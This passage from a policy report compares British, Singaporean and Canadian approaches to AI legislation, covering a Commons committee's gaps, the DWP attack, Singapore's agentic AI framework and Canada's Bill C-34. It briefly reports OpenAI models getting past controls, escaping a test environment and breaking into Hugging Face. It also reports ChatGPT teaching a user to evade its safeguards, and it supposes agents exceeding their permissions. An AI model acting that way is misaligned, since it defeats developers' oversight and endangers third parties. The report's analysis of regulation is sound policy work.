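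This is the closest the government came to a binding rule on alignment failure, but it may not cover the companies where such failures begin. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and Narayan spoke of consulting the operators who would have to meet any new requirements. Officials would learn something useful if a hospital had to report that an AI agent had nearly shut down its records system, but the same duty would not require OpenAI to report an escape from its own test environment.

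### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee took evidence on 13 October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from the leading companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) shows that the committee also planned to assess the protections proposed for the cyber security bill. It published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belonged to the governing party.

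The members concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and they identified ten gaps:

1. nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
2. the state has no statutory power to gain access to models;
3. no independent body verifies developers' safety claims;
4. there are too few controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release;
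5. developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. developers do not have to report incidents;
7. the state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
8. safeguards are too weak where a release is irreversible;
9. liability and redress are inadequate;
10. whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of these would matter to a government trying to catch an alignment failure early. The fourth covers internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which a law limited to released products would miss. The eighth is most relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers can't recall downloaded copies after discovering a danger.

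The first gap the committee identified affects how useful it would be to close the others. Suppose AISI's scientists find that a new model can carry out most of an attack on a company's network. They can measure that ability, but deciding whether it is dangerous enough to delay the release means judging how much risk the public should bear. At present the developer makes that judgement under its own safety policy. The committee wants the government to make it, with advice from scientists, and to answer to Parliament for it.

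A regulator could also enforce a published threshold, and companies could plan for it, but keeping it current would be difficult. The committee wants regulation to become more flexible, and ministers proposed adjustable thresholds in 2024 for the same reason. But if ministers can easily raise a threshold, companies can lobby them to do so.

The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the first to disclose the July break-in. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, there would have been no outside victim to report the incident. A reporting duty would help in such a case only if Parliament defined incidents to include near misses and events inside a developer's own systems. If the duty applied only to harm in Britain, OpenAI might not have had to report even the July break-in.

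A statutory power of access would let British officials demand a model before release instead of asking for it. They would have some means of enforcing the demand, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. But compulsion might produce worse tests. Evaluators learn more when a company's engineers explain how a model works and supply a version without its usual safeguards, and a company that resents the law could hand over the model and do little else. Parliament could require technical help too, but it would be harder to judge whether a company had really helped than to check that it had delivered the model.

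The power to stop a model matters when AISI and a developer disagree, because today the developer's view prevails. Britain's medicines regulator can already require manufacturers to take unsafe medical devices off the market, as ministers noted in 2024. A similar order could cut off British customers from a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It could not remove an open-weight model from computers that already hold it, or prevent someone abroad from using a banned model to attack Britain.

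The committee does not think that closing these gaps one by one would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argues that regulation is good for growth, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but the estimate does not measure how much of that gain depends on regulation.

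### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Ingham (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*, that Narayan had called a major AI cyberattack on Britain inevitable. On 26 November, eight days after the committee published its report, an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. The services were still offline on 1 December, although payments continued.

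On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions about the attack from the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first said the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack enabled by AI tools. In the same answer he then said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack." His office used only the first, more cautious wording that day.

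The government did not name a suspect, a model or the agency that made the assessment, and Burnham did not explain whether people carried out the attack with AI's help or AI agents did it themselves. Officials said they had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. The attack's speed is a reasonable clue that AI was involved, because software can search a network much faster than a person, but attackers used fast automated tools long before language models existed. Without the technical findings, outsiders could not judge how much difference AI had made.

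This makes the attack weak evidence for a law on frontier developers, however serious it was for the department. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, called it deliberate and malicious, which points to misuse rather than alignment failure. If the attackers used an open-weight model, a stop order would not have taken it away from them. The National Cyber Security Centre had recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but it stressed that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations should get the basics of defence right.

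The government's first response fits that diagnosis. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of cyber defences in every department. Ministers also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit themselves to reviewing whether its new rules should cover government services, according to *Burnham*, an article by Self (2026) for Politics.co.uk. The attack therefore quickly led to a proposed change to legislation, but ministers promised only to consider duties for government departments and proposed none for AI developers.

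### Burnham's warning

At the same hearing, Burnham gave MPs a much broader warning that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" because systems might soon improve themselves without human direction and in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

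He also asked AISI to publish a letter that its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, had sent him. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

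AISI's leaders added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once it was under way. This is another instance of the evidence dilemma, raised this time by the people whose tests were supposed to inform British regulation. In 2024 ministers described those tests as an early warning system for some of the most worrying risks and said they would legislate once they understood the risk well enough. AISI's leaders were now warning that, for perhaps the gravest risk, ministers might not reach that understanding in time.

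The present government never formally adopted its predecessor's five conditions, but they remain the most detailed British statement of what would justify a law. Most of them had strong support by the end of November 2026.

| Condition from February 2024 | Evidence by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards no longer adequate | AISI's leaders see no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable models |
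| Targeted measures available | The Commons committee made recommendations on each of its ten gaps |
| Voluntary measures not dependable | Ministers had to work to keep AISI's access |
| Existing legal powers not enough | Ministers partly conceded this in 2024, and two parliamentary committees found gaps in 2026 |
| No undue damage to innovation | In dispute |

A government that wanted to legislate under the 2024 conditions could have made a respectable case. The evidence for the first condition is the easiest to challenge, because AISI's leaders were writing about future systems and stressed their uncertainty. Someone could also argue that voluntary access had worked, because AISI still had it.

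Burnham chose diplomacy and hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree an international compact with four "guardrails": human control, transparency, independent checks and the prevention of misuse. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risk. These aims closely match several of the gaps the committee identified, but the committee also wants Britain to start legislating at home.

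### Reynolds's objection and Byrne's reply

Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that the government would not legislate alone because it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release and said no single country could pass such a law. He thought having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

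Britain could lose a good deal from a ban or boycott. In two pilot programmes, government experts used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software belonging to 18 departments. After the DWP attack, it would be hard to justify a measure that left British defenders with weaker tools than their attackers. Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator. Ministers might then learn about a dangerous capability only when the public did.

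Britain is more likely to lose AISI's early access to models than the products themselves, because a developer that withdrew its products would give up revenue, whereas one that stopped sending AISI its unreleased models would lose very little. Officials are therefore right to worry about AISI's access under a law that annoyed the companies and gave AISI no powers. But a law could make early access for AISI a condition of selling in Britain, so that a developer could avoid the tests only by giving up its British customers.

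The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The leading American companies have continued to sell there, though some have launched certain products later than elsewhere. This suggests that binding rules do not necessarily drive developers out. It is weaker evidence about Britain, whose market is much smaller, or about a duty to submit models for testing before release, which would be more intrusive than most reporting rules.

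Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, and this weakens Reynolds's claim that there would be nobody to regulate. Foreign manufacturers of cars and medicines follow British rules to sell in Britain, and nobody concludes that Parliament must wait for a treaty. But Reynolds's main worry was that companies might choose not to sell, and Parliament's power to set terms does not remove that risk. Byrne's reply also does not address pressure from Washington, which could discourage a willing American company from sharing an unreleased model.

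Regulating sales also misses some of the most worrying cases. His committee acknowledges that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction and that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. People can download open-weight models without buying anything. A law on sales could regulate unreleased models only indirectly, for example by requiring companies that sell AI in Britain to report serious incidents anywhere in their operations.

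Reynolds's objection is strongest against testing duties and stop orders, which could delay a launch and cost a developer a great deal. It is much weaker against mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections, which would cost far less. A company that left the British market to avoid them would also face damaging questions about what it had to hide. Ministers could start with those measures and still go slowly on the rest for fear of losing access to models.

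Under the conditions of 2024, evidence that models are becoming more capable would strengthen the case for a law. Under Reynolds's argument about losing access, the same evidence also strengthens the case against one, because losing a more capable model would do more harm. A more damaging attack or a more alarming test result would not answer his objection. He would need to see that developers would stay, or that other countries would adopt the same rules.

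Burnham's compact is meant to achieve the second of these, but Parliament would still have to decide whether to legislate. An international agreement does not by itself impose duties on companies under British law, so ministers would have to introduce a bill to make the compact binding on developers in Britain.

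## Singapore: legislating where existing law is shown to fall short

Singapore's government promises to legislate on AI where existing law proves inadequate. This gap test resembles those of India and Australia, and so far it has led ministers to amend existing statutes. In a mid-2026 overview, the law firm HSF Kramer found no AI-specific legislation in Singapore.

Between May and August 2026, three members of Parliament asked what would lead the government to introduce binding AI rules. The replies fill little more than a page, but they are the closest Singapore has come to setting out conditions for such rules, like the five Britain published in 2024.

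### The agentic AI framework

In May the question was about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. On 22 January 2026 Singapore had published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which it describes as the first such guidance from any government. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) sets out its four parts:

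- Before using an agent, an organisation should assess which systems and data it can reach, how much it can do alone and how an error might spread, and then set limits.
- People should remain accountable, with clear responsibilities and points at which someone has to approve the agent's next step.
- Technical controls should include safety tests, monitoring, isolated test environments and protection against an agent gaining more access than it should have.
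- Users should get training and information, and be able to intervene or switch the agent off.

These precautions could help against alignment failure as well as misuse. An agent that needs a person's approval to delete records can't delete them on its own initiative, as long as the control works. OpenAI's models got past such controls in July. The framework is also voluntary.

Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what triggers would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied on 6 May by describing the guidance (MDDI, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users that they are dealing with an agent.

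The ministry named no trigger. It said that the uses of agents and their safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary. This did not answer Lim's question, because the framework would still be voluntary after any adjustment.

### Three considerations and a condition

Two weeks later the Government of Singapore published its *NAIS update*, a revision of the National AI Strategy. The government promised to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", though it had found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks. It also said it would assess the need for a law covering AI in every sector.

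Alex Yeo, an MP from the governing party, quoted the promise back to the ministry and asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation. On 7 July, MDDI (2026) gave three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It added that if the government found existing measures inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed", it would ensure "timely implementation".

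| Part of the test | What the ministry left open |
|---|---|
| How people deploy the AI | Which uses are risky enough to need a law |
| The nature of the harm | How severe or common it must be |
| Whether existing measures work | What evidence would show that they do not |
| Whether officials can design a suitable response | How long they may spend looking for one |

The reply contains no number, no deadline and no indicator that an outsider could follow. But it refers to harm that "may be caused", so the ministry can act before anyone is hurt. This makes the test broader than most of India's guidelines, which call for proof of actual harm.

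The ministry gave two examples to show that existing legislation already covers many AI risks. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI. Employers that use AI tools must follow the fair-hiring rules in the Workplace Fairness Act, but the ministry called that act "upcoming". India's committee had likewise relied on a data protection act that was not yet in force.

The employment example also leaves out the other half of Yeo's question, whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. A fair-hiring law governs the result, so an employer could comply by using software that rejects applicants fairly, without any human review.

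The condition about a suitable response seems sensible, since an unworkable law helps nobody, and Britain's 2024 list has a similar item. But it also lets the ministry accept that the law has a gap and still do nothing. This matters most for alignment failure, which researchers do not yet know how to prevent reliably. Singapore could wait a very long time if a suitable response has to prevent such failures. If a duty to report them is enough, officials could design one now, as Casper and colleagues argue.

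In August Cai Yinzhou, also from the governing party, asked whether requirements for high-consequence uses of agents would become mandatory, and what standard of care applied to organisations that deploy agents. MDDI (2026) replied on the 5th, pointing to the January framework and, on mandatory rules, referring Cai to the July reply. It did not set out a legal standard of care or mention the Hugging Face break-in, though Cai had not asked about the break-in. No fuller answer seems to have followed by early December.

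### The election law of 2024

In its July reply, the ministry gave one example of a gap it had found and closed. In October 2024 Parliament debated the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill, which bans certain fake content about election candidates. Because the government has cited this law as an example of its test in use, the evidence behind the law is a better guide to how the government decides than the wording of the test.

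The gap in existing law was fairly narrow. Under a 2019 law against online falsehoods, ministers could already order corrections or removals one item at a time. MDDI argued in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) that this was not enough during a campaign and that election law needed its own powers against deepfakes of candidates.

Most of the evidence of harm to elections came from abroad. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024) describes automated calls in January 2024 that used a fake of President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire. Teo also told MPs about a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing election rigging, which spread just before the vote in 2023. The politician had led in the polls but lost. Teo conceded that nobody could say whether the recording was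 the reason.

Teo's figures were weaker. She cited the technology company Sumsub, which had found three times as many deepfake incidents in India as a year earlier, more than 15 times as many in Indonesia and more than 16 times as many in South Korea. These countries had held or planned elections, but she did not say how many of the incidents were related to voting. She also cited a study in which more than six in ten Singaporeans worried about deepfakes at the next election, which does not show that deepfakes had caused harm.

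She then played MPs a video of herself that turned out to be fake. One person had made it in an hour with software anyone could get online. This was a small-scale capability signal because it showed what a stranger could do to any candidate.

Singapore legislated without first seeing deepfakes harm one of its elections. The ministry had seen malicious deepfakes at home, but the cases it mentioned were scams and extortion. In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), Teo said the bill was based on a study of global trends and a realistic assessment of what could happen in Singapore. She acknowledged that nobody could know in advance how much fake content would alter an election, and asked why the country should take the risk.

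Singapore therefore acted on foreign cases, a demonstration and a plausible forecast. That was a low standard of proof, and a reasonable one given how little the law restricts. The ban covers content only if it meets all four of these tests:

1. it is, or includes, online election advertising;
2. someone generated or altered it digitally, with or without AI;
3. it shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do;
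4. it is realistic enough for some members of the public reasonably to believe it.

The ban applies only from when an election is formally called until the polls close. During that time the returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take content down. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

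Ministers also rejected broader versions of the ban. They decided that banning all political deepfakes during elections was unnecessary, because a campaign that uses AI to improve a backdrop does not mislead anyone. Some MPs wanted to cover fake endorsements by celebrities, but Teo asked how influential a person would have to be and who would decide. In practice, a "suitable response" meant a rule with a clear boundary and an official who could enforce it.

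MPs supported the bill unanimously, 36 days after the ministry introduced it. Opposition MP He Ting Ru spoke for it but questioned its exemptions for news agencies and private messages (He, 2024, *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*). The law was in place for the 2025 general election (Chelvan and Chan, 2025, *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*).

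This precedent suggests that Singapore can legislate before a disaster, but several things made this case unusually easy. An election was due by November 2025, which gave ministers a deadline. Election law already provided for an enforcement officer and takedown orders. The members of parliament voting on the bill were also among the likely victims. A law on AI agents that escape their developers' control would have none of these advantages, and the developer would probably be abroad.

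Singapore took the same approach to sexual images, amending an existing code. HSF Kramer describes a criminal law bill, read a second time in November 2025, that would make it an offence to use generative AI to create intimate images of people without their consent.

### Guidelines as a trial stage

In its July reply, the ministry described voluntary guidance as a way to help prepare legislation. It said companies may not have to comply with sector guidelines at first, but the guidelines give regulators useful feedback for later policy. One of its examples was the work of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator.

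MAS began by reviewing major banks' use of AI in 2024, and published good practices that December. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, it then consulted on draft guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, published a toolkit in March that it had developed with 24 financial firms, and issued the final guidelines on 7 October.

The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, and firms to manage those risks from development to use. Firms must also answer for AI they buy from others, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so a bank is still responsible if a purchased model wrongly refuses loans.

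None of these expectations applies yet. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that firms should meet those on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. The draft proposed a shorter, single transition period of 12 months, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final deadline falls almost three years after the consultation opened. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

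The guidelines will not be binding even in 2028. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that a firm commits no offence and pays no civil penalty for departing from MAS guidelines. But MAS may judge the firm to be riskier overall and require it to correct the deficiencies. Because banks depend on MAS for their licences, they are unlikely to treat the guidelines as optional.

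This pressure is harder to reproduce elsewhere. No Singaporean authority licenses the developers of frontier models, and the agentic AI framework covers organisations in every sector, including many sectors that have no regulator as powerful as MAS. In those sectors, a trial of voluntary rules will mostly show how companies behave when they are willing to follow them.

Such a trial also covers only part of the ministry's test. MAS will learn which controls banks can operate and what they cost, which should help it design a suitable response. It will learn much less about whether existing measures are failing, because that depends on someone finding and reporting the failures.

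### Incident reporting

Singapore's recent plans contain little on how officials would hear of such failures. The governance chapter of the Government of Singapore's updated strategy covers testing tools, safety research and new standards, but not incident reporting. K&L Gates' summary of the agentic framework covers monitoring by organisations that use agents, but lists no channel for reporting the results to the government. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI did discuss incident reporting, but it is also voluntary.

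The strategy puts more weight on testing. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, companies have independent firms test their AI applications for risks, and by May 2026 the firms had tested 30 applications across 14 sectors. The government says the lessons will inform policy. These lessons are probably useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot. But companies that volunteer for tests are likely to be more careful than average, and testing a finished application reveals little about a model that an overseas laboratory has not yet released.

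The ministry has other sources of evidence, since sector regulators talk to the firms they supervise and scam victims go to the police. These channels suit misuse, where somebody usually notices a loss. But suppose a logistics company's AI agent gives itself access to the payroll system, and an engineer shuts it down before it does any damage. That near miss would be good evidence that existing safeguards are weak, but the company would have no general duty to tell anyone.

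### Flexibility and a test nobody can fail

The government has a serious case for flexibility. People are still working out what to use agents for, and a threshold that looks sensible this year may be useless the next, as happened with training-compute thresholds. Banks and hospitals also face different risks, and their regulators know those sectors better than a central ministry does. Ministers can also point out that they changed election law before a deepfake had disrupted a Singaporean vote.

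Singapore also has a commercial incentive to keep its options open on AI law, because it is courting large technology companies. The strategy is a plan to make the country an AI hub, and it records commitments of S$23.5 billion from Amazon's cloud business and S$7 billion from Microsoft. Ministers do not cite investment as a reason to hold back on AI law, and they plan a statute that would raise environmental standards for data centres.

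The questions from Lim, Yeo and Cai suggest the opposing case, that a government can't be held to a test it has never specified. If AI agents at several clinics cancelled hundreds of appointments by mistake, the ministry could say that the harm was minor, that the clinics should have followed the guidance, or that nobody had yet designed a suitable response. Each answer would be consistent with the July reply, even if ten times as many appointments were cancelled. Companies also can't tell which failures would bring regulation.

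The election law only partly answers this. It shows that the government will sometimes act on modest evidence, but ministers chose the example after the fact. Nobody could have used the July test in early 2024 to predict that fake videos of candidates would meet it and fake endorsements by celebrities would not.

The ministry could be more specific without committing itself to an automatic trigger. It could publish the indicators it watches, such as the number of times agents exceed their permissions in each sector, and set a date for deciding whether any part of the agentic framework should become compulsory. MAS has set dates up to two years ahead, even though AI is changing as quickly in banks as elsewhere.

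## Canada: after the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada tried to pass a general AI law before it had much evidence of harm. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The bill was still in committee when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced an equally broad replacement. Its narrower bill on social media and chatbots was in committee, and ministers were citing a mass shooting to defend it.

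### A law without thresholds

Most of AIDA's duties would have applied to "high-impact systems". The bill defined these as systems that met criteria in regulations that officials had not yet written. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, monitor it and publish a plain description of it.

The company would also have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to. The words "likely to" could have covered some near misses. But the bill counted only harm to individuals: physical or psychological injury, damage to their property, or economic loss. If a model had broken into a company's servers without harming any individual, its developer might not have had to report it.

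Critics objected that the government was asking MPs to approve duties without telling them whom the duties would bind. The government wanted to put the detail in regulations because it can amend those faster than a statute, and it expected to take about two years after the bill passed to write them. Until then, nobody could have said whether a general chatbot was a high-impact system.

In late 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments addressed much of the objection, but they came more than a year after the bill was introduced.

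### The voluntary code

In September 2023 Champagne launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. He meant it as a stopgap until AIDA took effect, and it became the fallback when AIDA lapsed.

Companies that sign the code promise, among other things, to watch for harmful uses after release and to keep a database of reported incidents, but they do not promise to send the database to the government. AIDA's duty to notify the minister would have given the government some of that evidence, and the code contains no equivalent duty. OpenAI was not among the first companies to sign.

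### Tumbler Ridge

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Solomon soon said that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and that he wanted the economy to benefit from AI. The government had already invested about C$742 million in its national AI strategy since 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a ministerial briefing note. Solomon did not publish a test for new law like Britain's five conditions, and his view of what would justify one became clearer only after a disaster.

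In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to culture minister Marc Miller, reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to refer the case to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

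Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the ministers wanted "concrete" safety steps. They said afterwards that the company had offered no substantial new ones. According to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), they would give OpenAI a chance to return with a plan before they considered legislation. This is the closest the government came to stating what would trigger legislation, and it resembles the British condition that voluntary measures must have proved unreliable.

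OpenAI replied within two days. O'Leary wrote that the company had already loosened its referral criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a date. She said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. Solomon answered that the letter lacked a detailed plan and that "all options remain on the table".

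Solomon then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March to have the company review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman agreed to report on the systems OpenAI was building to identify high-risk users, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model. By 10 April, he said, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

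All of this depended on OpenAI's consent. The way evidence about the shooter has since come out shows how little the Canadian authorities could obtain on their own.

| Evidence | How it came out |
|---|---|
| First ChatGPT account, banned in June 2025 | OpenAI told police after the shooting |
| Second account | OpenAI found it once the shooter's name was public, and told police |
| Some of the conversations | An American journalist revealed them in September 2026 |
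| Documents sought by British Columbia's privacy commissioner | OpenAI was challenging the order to produce them in late October |

The journalist's report revealed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). This was misuse rather than an alignment failure in the strict sense, because the user wanted the help, though OpenAI presumably did not want its model to give it. Until September, the public debate had been about whether the company should have called the police, but the model's conduct is at least as relevant to a regulator.

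Meanwhile, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that a single telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's claim depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack. A lawsuit may force the release of documents that a regulator could not get, though usually long after the harm.

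### From the shooting to Bill C-34

On 4 June Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes a safety approach of modernising privacy and online safety laws, strengthening the country's AI safety capabilities and better protecting government systems. The strategy pointed to separate laws on particular problems rather than a second AIDA, and the government introduced a privacy bill the same month. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

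Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed on 10 June, 106 days after the ministers' meeting with OpenAI. The government says the bill is needed because voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* cites evidence of these harms, for example that one in four Canadians aged 12 to 17 has reported cyberbullying and that police have recorded a significant increase in online child sexual abuse. These figures concern online life in general. The government gives no figures for chatbots, saying only that they sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations.

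The shooting probably explains why the bill covers chatbots. A revised online harms bill was already expected in February, but around the time of the OpenAI meeting Solomon would not say whether the government planned to regulate chatbots, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. On the day of the meeting, Owen and Hayes sent their memo urging Miller to include chatbots in the bill. Sexualised images made with Grok had also put pressure on the government, but Miller has kept mentioning Tumbler Ridge, including when he defended the bill before the Commons heritage committee on 1 December.

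House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) gives chatbot operators several duties:

- They must reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as material that incites violence.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to self-harm, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being on the other end.
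- They must reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviours, including posing as a person or a doctor, manipulating users into emotional dependence, and encouraging violence.
- They must submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

### The missing duty to call the police

None of these requires an operator to tell the police about a dangerous user. The safety plan must describe the criteria, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to refer a user to the police, so an operator with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

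David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, where the shooting happened, had wanted a national threshold at which AI companies must report, with consequences if they do not. He argued that this would also protect companies, since a firm that follows a clear legal rule need not worry that it has breached a user's privacy. When the bill came out, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed much of it but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had sought (B.C. government, 2026). Fraser Valley Today reported her saying that Miller had told her the federal government preferred guidelines.

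There is a serious argument for Miller's position. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist proposes making companies disclose more about how they handle such cases instead of making them report users to the police. O'Leary notes that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. On a service with 500 million users, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would send police the names of 5,000 people who had planned nothing. A company that could be fined for missing a killer but not for a false alarm would tend to report too many people.

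A reporting duty would also have failed in this case if Parliament had set it at the threshold OpenAI was using in 2025. The company reviewed the account and concluded that it did not meet that threshold. A lower threshold would have changed the outcome, or someone outside the company who could check how it applied the existing one.

C-34 makes some progress on the second of these. The Commission would see each operator's criteria, how many times it had notified the police, and in what circumstances. But nothing listed for a chatbot's plan requires an operator to count the users it considered reporting but did not report. Had the bill been in force in 2025, OpenAI's plan would have described its threshold but left out the account the company banned in June. Regulations could add such a count without much burden and without sending anyone's name to the police. They could also impose further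 measures for users who express violent intentions, and that power is perhaps broad enough to include a duty to notify.

### Thresholds left to regulation again

The bill therefore shares AIDA's problem of leaving key issues to later regulations. Torys (2026), a law firm, counts more than 30 separate regulation-making powers for the Commission. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that the government has left dozens of key issues to regulations, and reports that one MP defended this by claiming that a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada called the bill a good first step whose effectiveness depends on those details.

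C-34 is still much more specific than AIDA was. An MP reading it can see that ChatGPT would have to interrupt a user who threatens to kill someone. Solomon said in September that Canada would have a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*), and the bill includes compliance orders and financial penalties. But it sets no date for coming into force, and the cabinet would decide that by order.

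On 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the bill is likely to pass in roughly the form Miller wants. Most of the argument in committee has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Chatbots have had less attention, and MediaPolicy.ca does not describe police reporting as a main dispute.

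The bill would do little about alignment failure. Its duties apply only to conversational services that the public in Canada can use and that can simulate a human-like relationship. They would cover a chatbot that manipulated lonely users against its developer's wishes, but not the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Solomon has offered diplomacy on systems like the OpenAI model, saying on 23 September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

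### The breach of the export-permit system

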